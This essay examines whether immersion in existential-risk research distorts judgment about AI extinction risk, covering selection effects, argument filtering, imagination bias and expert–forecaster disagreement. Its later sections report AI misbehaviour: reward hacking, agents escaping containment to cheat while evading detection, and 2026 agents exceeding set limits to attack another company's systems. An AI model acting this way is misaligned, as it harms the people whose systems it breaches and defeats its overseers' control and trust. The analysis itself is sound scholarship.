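# Checking one's own bias about existential risk: does immersion in the subject distort judgment?

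## What bias and immersion mean when the risk is extinction

People who study how humanity might end, and especially how artificial intelligence might end it, tend to think that outcome is more likely than other people do. Anyone who worries about it will eventually be asked whether they believe it because of the evidence or because they spend their days among people who believe it. The question is fair but harder than it sounds, because both can be true. Physicists, for example, spend their days among people who believe in electrons, and they also have good evidence that electrons exist.

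It also applies to the other side. Someone who builds AI systems for a living, or who has argued for years that the danger is a fantasy, also spends time among people who share their views. These arguments easily turn personal. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander impugned the psychologist Steven Pinker's honor in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

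### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and Bostrom includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would qualify, but a world war with conventional weapons would not, because the survivors could rebuild.

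Immersion is long exposure to a subject through study, work, friends and reading, and the commitments that exposure brings. An example is a researcher who has spent eight years at an AI safety group, is married to a colleague and reads the same forums every night.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. In her influential review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to arrive at a particular answer. In her example, a student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls more of her past successes than her failures. She looks for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, finds one, and doesn't notice that she searched only part of her memory. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity". Kunda also argues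 that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a decent case for it, and that they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's record justifies. An engineer is overconfident if he gives ten cost estimates as ranges, says he is 90% sure of each, and the actual cost falls outside the range for five of them.

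A selection effect is a pattern caused by who or what gets into a sample rather than by what happens to them afterward. Professional basketball players are tall because teams pick tall people, not because playing makes them grow.

### Why experience does not correct the estimates

In most trades, people find out when they are wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only when the feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, but someone who estimates the chance of extinction never gets that kind of feedback.

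Human extinction, as Bostrom told the journal Global Policy, "has never happened in all of human history". People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by living through many of them, but Bostrom points out that trial and error is useless against a disaster that allows no second try. Surviving also doesn't show that a past fear was foolish. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people involved had to act on what they knew then.

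Survival is also weak evidence of who judged better. Suppose a worrier puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, and humanity is still here in 2101. The worrier had given survival a 90% chance and the skeptic 99.9%. After eight decades, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust the skeptic only a little more, at about 53 to 47. If humanity had gone extinct, no observer would be left to compare the forecasts.

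The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's better record on other questions is not a reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any election, and a forecaster can habitually overestimate rare dangers and still have an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event is given a probability of one in a hundred. The two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing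 the better forecaster ahead under the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

Those numbers depend heavily on the mix of questions. If the cautious forecaster were asked only about one-in-a-million events and said 1% each time, his estimate would look badly wrong after about three hundred of them failed to happen. But nobody can assemble three hundred independent extinction risks to ask about. A forecaster who says one in a million also has no more of a track record on extinction than one who says one in ten. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a low estimate if the disaster happens, but after an extinction nobody would be left to calculate the score.

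Where data or a theory exist, they can stand in for a record. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can extrapolate to the large ones. But extrapolation quickly becomes unreliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took a catalog of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, extended the trend in deaths per attack to the whole human population, and got a 3 in a billion probability of extinction over the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take the figure seriously, since the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more. AI has no trend to extrapolate, at least none that bears on machines nobody has built yet.

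That leaves people to estimate the risk by judging arguments, and their estimates vary enormously. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. He also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, asked college graduates about extinction by 2100. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the odds of death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Changing the format of the question changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. At least one of those medians is very wrong, and the respondents had no experience that could help them work out which.

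This does not make all such judgment worthless. Some premises of an argument for AI risk, such as how fast AI systems improve or how they behave under test, can be checked within months, even though the conclusion can't. Still, Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning is that people must be able to build a decent case for what they want to believe, and this restrains them little when decent cases are easy to build in either direction.

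### Four explanations of the link

Suppose people immersed in the subject do worry more. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 0.38%. At least four processes could produce such a gap.

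People who are already worried about extinction may be more likely to enter the field. Few people choose to work on a danger they consider imaginary, and those who look into it and are reassured tend to work on something else, so the field's average opinion leaves out their estimates. If this selection fully explains the field's worry, newcomers should arrive already worried and be no more worried five years later. People randomly assigned to study the subject should not change their opinions on average. The field's average opinion would then be a poor guide to the risk, even though each member might reason as well as anyone else.

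Immersion may raise worry because studying the subject gives people evidence that outsiders lack. If so, the coin-toss students' estimates should change, and good arguments should change them more than bad ones. An outsider who reads the same material carefully should end up close to the insiders. Good news should lower estimates. Immersed people should also do better on related questions that time will settle, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, because understanding a subject should help them see its next step a little sooner.

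Studying a risk may also distort judgment without supplying evidence. A claim that one hears daily comes to seem obvious. titotal describes how a prominent thinker, asked about some new danger, might throw out a figure of 5%. Others have that number in mind when they give their own estimates, the rest of the community defers to these clever people, and soon 5% is the moderate view. Had the first person said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. Fiction can also distort judgment. Bostrom suspected a "good-story bias", which leads people to overrate dangers that make good films. But he thought that correcting for it might well raise estimates of the total risk, because sudden extinction with no heroes makes a dull film and so seems farfetched. Worry should grow with exposure whether people are learning or their judgment is being distorted, so a survey that records only years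 in the field and level of worry cannot distinguish the two. If distortion is the cause, weak arguments should persuade people nearly as well as strong ones when heard often enough, worry should fade in people who move away from the subject and learn nothing new, and immersed people should be no more accurate than others on questions that are later settled.

Lastly, jobs and friendships may reward the view. If these rewards shape people's estimates, people should shift when they change employers, sound more alarmed in public than in an anonymous poll, and become less alarmed when alarm is no longer rewarded. The crudest version of this explanation concerns money. A current example is *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, which treats the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on the public. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander,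 2026) tests that version. It cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against profit as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the influence of non-financial rewards. An academic with no financial stake in AI can still enjoy the thought that his subject decides the fate of the species, and so can a safety researcher who would otherwise, as titotal remarks, be working on technical software problems.

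These processes can all operate at once in the same person. Only distortion and reward are biases in reasoning, so it matters to separate them from the others before anyone gives or takes offense. People sometimes find such biases in themselves. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* describes how a member of an online forum gave up a plan to work on AI safety after tracing most of the belief behind it to self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning, misleading language and anchoring on numbers that nobody had justified. The writer now thinks there is a good argument that AI safety work has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being effective. It is hard to imagine a track record that would justify such a figure, so finding a bad reason for one estimate evidently does not protect a person from overconfidence in the next.

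### Builders and dismissers

The four processes can shape optimistic beliefs as well as gloomy ones. People who build AI entered a field that attracts those who expect the technology to change the world. They have learned a good deal about how the systems work and where they fail, which is evidence. They also hear every day from colleagues that engineering solved the last problem and will solve the next, and their salaries and standing depend on the work going ahead. Bostrom noticed this difficulty early, pointing out that safety reviews of hazardous physics experiments often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in those experiments. But building AI can also make people fearful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a community that constantly tells itself how powerful its technology is may quite reasonably start to fear it.

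People who dismiss the risk can be biased too, and those who ask the worried where their belief came from should answer the same question about their own. A critic of technological hype probably disliked hype before he took up AI. He may know the history of failed predictions better than the people he criticizes, and that history is also evidence. But if his friends find the topic laughable, he will hear few good arguments for taking it seriously, and if he has mocked it in print for ten years, he will find it harder to change his mind. titotal lists two habits that favor this side in particular: the ostrich effect, which is avoiding information that might cause distress, and normalcy bias, which is assuming that the future will be much like the present.

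### Where the positions divide

People take four positions on whether immersion distorts judgment about extinction risk. Some hold that immersion inflates worry, and that immersed people should lower their estimates. Others hold that immersion is mainly knowledge, so outsiders should revise their estimates instead. A third group thinks that people have motives for both alarm and calm, and that nobody should correct only for their opponents' motives. A fourth would set the question of bias aside, because they think an argument's soundness doesn't depend on the motives of the person making it. The disagreement depends largely on whether people can detect their own bias, whether studying the risk makes people more worried, and whether immersed people forecast better than others.

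## The case that immersion inflates worry

People who study existential risk could be more worried than the public simply because worried people are more likely to enter the field, even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose that 10,000 people hear the argument that AI might wipe out humanity, and that 10% of them leaned toward worry before they had studied anything. Of those 1,000, 20% go to work on the problem. Of the other 9,000, only 1% do, perhaps because the pay is good or the puzzles are interesting. The field then has 290 members, 200 of whom are worried. A poll would find that 69% of the field fears extinction, compared with 10% of the public, even though studying the subject changed nobody's mind.

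Departures widen the gap because unworried members have less reason to stay. If 5% of the worried members and 20% of the unworried leave each year, 84% of those remaining after five years are worried.

An outsider who knew the entry rates could correct for the effect. The odds of worry within the original field are 200 to 90. Worried people were twenty times as likely to join, so dividing by twenty gives the odds in the original audience, one to nine. If worried people had been only twice as likely to join, the same field would imply that slightly more than half of the audience leaned toward worry, a very different judgment of the argument. Entry rates are hard to measure because people who dismiss the argument and go on to do something else leave no record of their reaction.

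The effect is easy to find in other fields. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, reports that a friend who trades cryptocurrency said the business plans of nearly all the startups in that industry make sense only if bitcoin has a high enough chance of rising at least fivefold. Even if each founder estimated the price as honestly as he could, the industry will still consist of the people whose estimates came out high.

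Differences in who enters the field can shift its average estimate without distorting anyone's judgment. Individual judgment suffers when a newcomer treats that average as the verdict of informed people. For example, a student who privately thinks the risk is 1% joins a group where the usual figure is 10%. She reflects that her colleagues have thought about it for longer, and settles on 5%. The next student to arrive will count her as one more informed person who takes the risk seriously. Some of the field's apparent agreement may therefore result from who chose to enter it.

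Selection can't explain everyone's worry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the most pessimistic groups in the field, began as an attempt to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became worried only after some years of questioning his assumption that all would go well. Since he entered the field as an enthusiast, his worry must have come from the arguments or the people around him. We can't tell from his case how many others took the same path.

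### How arguments get filtered

The economist Philip Trammell describes a related filter in a blog post quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People who come across an unusual claim listen to a first round of argument and go on to a second only if the first seemed good enough. How good it seems to each person depends on its true strength plus some random error. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, because the others have stopped listening. Believers can then truthfully say that most people who have engaged with the arguments in depth agree with them.

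The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose a case has eight steps, a random 80% of listeners accept each one, and those who reject a step stop listening. Of 1,000 people who begin, 800 accept the first step and 640 the second. Only 210 hear the last step, and 168 of them accept it. So 80% of those who heard the whole case believe it, but only 17% of the original audience does, and that figure would not rise if everyone heard all eight steps. Each skeptic dropped out at a step that 80% of those who heard it accepted, so believers see her objection as a personal quibble. They see the next skeptic's objection, which is about a different step, the same way.

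How far this applies to AI depends on whether the conclusion needs every step. Many people who work on the risk think disaster could come by any of several routes, in which case a listener who rejects one route should still hear about the others. Skeptics reply that all the routes share some steps, such as an AI system becoming capable of overpowering humanity and a large catastrophe becoming a total one.

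Noosphere89 also quotes an exchange in which 1a3orn adds a corollary: if a movement's opening material is bad, its later claims will meet fewer objections, because the people best able to object left early. Fraudsters who send emails about Nigerian fortunes benefit from the same effect, since an absurd story puts off skeptics who would otherwise reply and back out later. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a leader is so abrasive that critics can't bear to read him or her, few critics will seem to have an answer.

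Belief affects the quality of the arguments as well as the audience for them. People who think that everyone alive may die have a strong reason to spend years preparing the case, answering objections, raising money and making good videos, while people who think the danger is imaginary usually have little reason to work on the subject. Hundreds of people work full time on AI risk, but very few are paid to argue that extinction is unlikely. Those who attack the idea in their spare time tend to have some other motive, such as political hostility, personal dislike, or enjoyment of mocking strange opinions, and their articles often show it. A conscientious beginner who reads both sides will therefore find careful essays on one and sneering on the other. She may reasonably conclude that the careful side is right, even though she would have found the same contrast if it were wrong.

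This gap in motivation doesn't show which side is right. The people who warned that certain refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer cared more than those who doubted them, and they were correct. The gap can also close. Opponents of action on climate change have produced a great deal of polished argument, because carbon taxes threaten wealthy people. AI regulation that threatened large profits would presumably have the same effect.

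Selection in who writes criticism weakens one common reason for believing in the risk, which is that its critics argue badly. In a comment under Noosphere89's post, the forum member Raemon recalls holding back for a time, aware that clever people can make a false conclusion sound convincing. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly from reading the critics, who did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 grants that bad criticism is some evidence for the claim being criticized, but thinks selection keeps it from being much. That seems right, because when the ablest doubters have no reason to write, the published criticism will be poor whether or not the risk is real.

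Defenders of the field reasonably reply that the selection of arguments usually does no more harm than making readers search a little longer. Every widely held claim has passed through filters unrelated to truth; people probably assert shorter sentences slightly more often, for example. The debate over AI risk has gone on for decades, with able advocates on both sides, so anyone who wants the objections can look them up. An imbalance of effort also matters less as a subject ages, because a major argument may still be missing after the first ten have been found, but probably not after the first thousand. Machine learning researchers also far outnumber the AI safety community, and they would welcome arguments that their work is harmless.

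The reply works for objections that somebody has written down, but less well for one that is only the impression of a neuroscientist who read one article, thought it silly, and went back to her lab. If a believer pressed her on the spot, her reasons would probably be weak, and he would have an answer ready. If she were paid to spend two years developing them, she might produce a strong objection, or she might discover that she had been wrong.

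### Philosophy of religion as a test case

Philosophy of religion is a useful comparison because both sides have had centuries to look for arguments. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in philosophy of religion, who know the arguments for God best.

Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but few atheist philosophers feel obliged to revise their opinion on learning this. They assume that believers are drawn to the subject because they believe, while philosophers who think there is no God choose other subjects. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols, in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013), go further and argue that bias and group loyalty affect the work itself, which they find unusually partisan. On this argument, if a philosopher of language may discount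 the majority view among specialists on God, a machine-learning engineer may discount the majority view among safety researchers on extinction.

The comparison also suggests that more searching does not solve the problem. Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence are over seven hundred years old, and any good library holds both the proofs and the objections. An untrained reader still needs considerable time to work out what the proofs claim and where, if anywhere, they go wrong. Specialists and their colleagues still disagree despite all that literature.

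But the comparison with philosophy of religion gives skeptics only limited support. Evolutionary biologists overwhelmingly accept evolution, and creationists attribute this to selection too, but fossils and genomes keep matching the biologists' predictions. AI risk seems to fall somewhere between philosophy of religion and evolutionary biology, since people can test some of its premises but not its conclusion. Many philosophers of religion also held their faith before they read any philosophy, often since childhood, whereas most people who worry about AI risk came to that belief as adults, and many say that an argument persuaded them. Selection by prior belief should therefore be weaker among them. Selection by temperament could still be strong, for example if the field attracts people who enjoy following an abstract argument to an alarming conclusion.

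### Risks that nobody can clear up

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, described another mechanism there, one that filters the dangers rather than the people. He suggests that when people first hear of a new threat to human survival, it may be reasonable to give it something like a 10% chance of leading to existential catastrophe by default. About nine times in ten, a much clearer view of the threat would then leave them less worried. But some threats are much easier to get clear about than others.

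Suppose there are ten such threats, and research can settle how serious five of them are but not the other five. Researchers study the first five and dismiss four or all five. The others stay at 10%, because nobody has found decisive evidence about them. The community then worries almost entirely about the threats it understands least, which are also the hardest to study.

Garfinkel thinks the actual list does look like this. People who study climate change have models with some record of success, and evidence about how humans and other species coped with past temperature changes. When he wrote, people who studied AI risk had loose analogies, abstract arguments built on ambiguous concepts, and observations of systems that played video games. Their only historical case was the evolution of human intelligence, which differs from AI in important ways. The philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as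 the greatest existential risk in his book *The Precipice*, calls it "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

Garfinkel doesn't treat this as proof of bias. A person can coherently think that AI would probably turn out to be a minor problem if she could see it clearly, and that because she can't, it deserves more of her attention than a danger she has measured. In the example, if one in ten such threats is deadly, then 10% is the right figure for each of the five that nobody can analyze. Bostrom has made a related point about very small estimates. Suppose an analysis puts a danger at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

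Worry about hard subjects is inflated, then, only if people start with too high an estimate. Garfinkel notices that some people who are very worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though they started near 50% and needed evidence to bring them down. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and need arguments to raise their estimate. When evidence is scarce, both groups stay close to where they began. Immersion could matter a good deal here, since people probably get their starting estimate from those around them, although Garfinkel doesn't press that claim. People can check one consequence of his argument. If clarity usually reassures people, estimates should fall as researchers learn more about today's AI systems, which are far more capable than those available when he wrote.

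### Imagining the end

People who work on extinction spend much of their time imagining how it might happen, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the finding to an experiment that Lee Ross and colleagues published in 1977. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why a later event in a patient's life might have happened, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they thought it more likely after explaining it.

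Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, or whether people must also explain it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the defending college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a postseason match for the best teams, but the two groups' predictions of wins and losses did not differ. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, which had no additional effect. Carroll concluded that people were judging likelihood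 by how easily an outcome came to mind.

Derek Koehler offered another account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of studies of this kind. To explain how something might happen, people temporarily assume that it will, then see how well the evidence fits. While doing so, they look for different facts and interpret the facts they have differently, at the expense of alternative hypotheses. On this view, any task that requires someone to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. This is a concern for people who study existential risk, because their work includes such tasks. For example, a safety researcher working out how to detect whether an AI system is deceiving its developers has to start by supposing that it is. Later work has not overturned the basic finding, which Tešić and Hahn describe as consistent. They add that people believe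 simple explanations more readily than complicated ones.

People also judge the same event to be more likely when its description lists the particular ways it could happen, and less likely when the description lists the ways it could fail to happen, as Amos Tversky and Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994). Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. A friend then asks for separate estimates for engineered diseases, seized weapons, a gradual loss of control over the economy, and anything else that might go wrong with AI. The answers might be 1.5%, 1%, 1% and 1%, which add up to 4.5%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave physicians brief clinical cases and found that they too discounted possibilities the description left unnamed, so professional training does not fully protect against this bias. People who write about extinction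 for a living have broken "AI kills everyone" into dozens of detailed scenarios, but they have seldom done the same for "things turn out more or less all right".

How the person arrived at each figure in the example doesn't show which one is correct. Someone who says 2% may have forgotten about diseases, and the list may have reminded her. The theory gives a reason to expect a higher number after long study of scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the earlier number was too low.

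Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect depended on how easily people could imagine contracting the disease. If the same holds for AI, a newcomer who tries and fails to imagine a takeover may come away reassured, while a colleague who has rehearsed the story for years finds it vivid and therefore likely. That would explain the gap between outsiders and insiders.

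The evidence for each link of this chain is uneven. The experiments dealt with elections, football and medical cases, and participants usually imagined one outcome, once, before giving an estimate. Hirt and Markman cite work in which the added confidence lasted a week, which is long for a laboratory effect but much shorter than a career. They also found that the bias disappeared when participants explained a second plausible outcome, even one that was not the opposite of the first. A researcher who argues with competent critics every week may do this without trying. The effect should be largest in someone who reads little besides scenarios of doom. By the same reasoning, we would expect an engineer who has spent years picturing ordinary technical progress to underestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

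### Motives and membership

Motivated reasoning adds to the mechanisms above, which need no dishonesty and hardly any self-interest. Zhang, who posts as Linch, works within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has supplied much of the money and staff for work on existential risk. Zhang lists conditions that make groups apt to reason toward the answer they want: an ideological stake in it, poor feedback, and little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. Zhang thinks effective altruism does badly on all three, though its habit of open debate counts in its favor.

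Zhang best illustrates how this feels from within with the story of a consultant who had once studied the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for the firm that made it. The firm paid him well and put no pressure on him. Rereading his article ten years later, he saw that he had shaded almost every choice slightly in the device's favor. Each estimate was reasonable, the reviewers had noticed nothing, and at the time he had thought himself objective. Small shadings like these compound when people estimate extinction risk by multiplying several probabilities, as they often do. Someone who says 80% at each of six steps, where an indifferent person would say 70%, ends with 26% instead of 12%.

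As evidence that this happens in practice, Zhang cited cases where someone had checked a group's estimate of its own usefulness. Critics of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, had found errors that mostly made the charities look better. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had assumed that 5% of its members would drop out each year, which proved too optimistic. An outside review of ALLFED, a group that plans for feeding people after a global disaster, produced lower estimates than the group's own.

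This evidence is thin, as Zhang admitted. The summary of *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* describes the evidence as "selection biased by my desire to find evidence", and in the discussion that followed, Zhang called the theoretical part stronger than the empirical one. Some of the errors could also have arisen without motivated reasoning. An organization that picks the two projects with the best estimates out of twenty will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high. And none of these cases concerned the probability of extinction. They suggest that people overrate the good they do. Someone whose work matters only if the risk is high has a similar reason to overrate the risk, but Zhang did not test whether such people do.

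The field's narrow membership makes errors of this sort harder to catch. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, argue that the field's most influential approach depends on a moral outlook few people share and neglects what other disciplines know about assessing risk. They want a more diverse field that studies how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. They regard studying the danger as vital and do not say it is small. Their criticism is a reason to trust the estimates less in both directions, since a narrow group can overlook dangers as well as exaggerate them.

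Critics within the movement have also observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety groups have their offices, often raise their estimates afterward. Taking people away from their usual friends and surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, including false ones. If the people a newcomer most admires treat a high estimate as a sign of clear thinking, he has a reason to find the arguments for it convincing. But those who have gone through this sometimes say that extinction by machine sounds like science fiction and the rest of society rewards people for laughing at it, so a person may need time with people who take the idea seriously before he can weigh it at all. A newcomer may also be learning from daily contact with people who build and test these systems.

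## The case that immersion is knowledge

Those who think immersion is mainly knowledge see no reason to treat expertise on extinction differently from expertise in medicine. When a dermatologist says a mole looks dangerous and a neighbor says it looks fine, most people believe the dermatologist, and they don't ask her to lower her estimate because she spends her days with other dermatologists. Those who hold this view can accept that worried people are more likely to study extinction, since someone who goes into medicine because illness frightens him can still learn to recognize cancer.

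They also deny that an opinion formed without study is a neutral starting point, because outsiders got their views somewhere too, often from films or headlines. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, found that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. In an account quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he says this is easy to understand. The forecasters had drawn a sensible conclusion from poor evidence, since someone who follows AI through headlines sees 75 years of overstatement, with the breakthrough always about thirty years away.

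Insiders may also have evidence that outsiders can't get. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for his work on neural networks, said that scientists at the leading AI companies usually notice a model's risks months before its public release, according to Dong Jing's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). A biology expert who took part in the tournament wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the superforecasters remained unconvinced about engineered diseases, partly because of a policy against sharing hazardous information. Such evidence is a real advantage, but outsiders have to take it on trust, and an insider with distorted judgment could also claim to have it.

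### Arguments that newcomers misread

Alexander wrote his essay because the tournament made him uncomfortable. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, about eleven times the domain experts' figure and even further above the superforecasters'. His main complaint was that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before. He suggested that even some of the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms. He also thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

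He breaks the case for extinction into steps: AI reaches human ability, it has aims that conflict with ours, and it succeeds in killing everyone. A newcomer can easily misread any of these. For example, she may take the second step to mean that machines will come to hate people, and reject it because machines have no feelings. Her objection doesn't apply to the usual claim, which is that a system pursuing almost any goal would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, and that people might get in its way.

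McCluskey describes how slowly such objections get cleared up. The tournament's organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of its 59 questions. McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out a mathematics of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had several more similar objections, which they never reached.

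Alexander found the objection about causes unimpressive. But one of his readers pointed out that Pearl's methods calculate effects only after someone supplies a map of what causes what, and that nobody had found a satisfactory way to learn that map from raw data, so the skeptic may have known more than he got credit for. Another reader thought the complaint absurd, because the arguments for AI extinction contain no difficult mathematics and a ten-year-old can follow them. In this reader's view, the participants understood the idea well and found it implausible.

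A third reader, who had taken part in the tournament, reported the opposite of McCluskey's experience. Most of the worried participants he met had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with its best critics. This complicates the claim that immersion is knowledge, because people can immerse themselves in different things. Training AI models and studying the arguments for why a machine would resist being switched off teach different things, and a person can have done either without the other.

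The superforecasters seem to have disagreed with the experts less about how capable AI would become than about what would happen afterward. The two groups gave similar forecasts of how AI would score on three standard tests in 2030. After the tournament, the institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) arrives by 2070, and their median estimate of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. They could have missed a step in the argument, or understood every step and rejected one. When the institute later gave skeptics many more hours with the arguments, their estimates barely changed, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main explanation.

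Alexander lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, which he said was as far as he could make it go. He stopped there because he had read McCluskey's account of what the skeptics said and thought it weak. Without such a reason, the argument from expertise easily becomes circular. The experts will always agree if only people who understand the argument count as experts, and only people who accept it count as having understood it.

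### Predictions that came true

A stronger argument for immersion is that people immersed in the subject predicted some of the behavior that AI systems later showed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), Paul Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained to earn a high score might learn to get the score without doing the job. Their example was a cleaning robot, rewarded when it sees no mess, that shuts off its own vision. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio described agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection.

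Another prediction concerns control. At a conference in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize with Bengio, worried that someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the smaller aims that serve a larger one. As Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he expected such a system to realize quickly that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with nearly everything else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published a version of this idea in 2008. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI got past the limits the company had set and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, though nobody had told them to take over another company's computers.

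In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls that summer's incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The incidents fit the 2016 prediction better than they fit Hinton's. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test would score them. The agents gained control of machines as a means to something else, as Hinton had predicted, but only on a small scale. In September 2026, Hinton was still warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), but no system has yet behaved that way.

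Dong reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, attributes the breakout to weak security around the agents and doubts that they have any built-in drive toward autonomy. Weak security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. A theory that systems will grab whatever helps them score doesn't depend on a drive toward autonomy either.

The 2016 prediction was also less purely theoretical than it may seem. Researchers had already seen simple programs exploit flaws in how people scored them, and the paper added the argument that the problem would persist as systems improved. This was still useful to get right, because many people would have guessed that a more intelligent system would cheat less, since it would better understand what its makers wanted.

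### Two late converts

Hinton and Bengio are the usual counterexamples to the claim that people worry about AI only because they spend time with others who do. Both came to worry while working outside that group, and both had a stake in the opposite conclusion because they had spent decades making neural networks work and had reason to be proud of the result.

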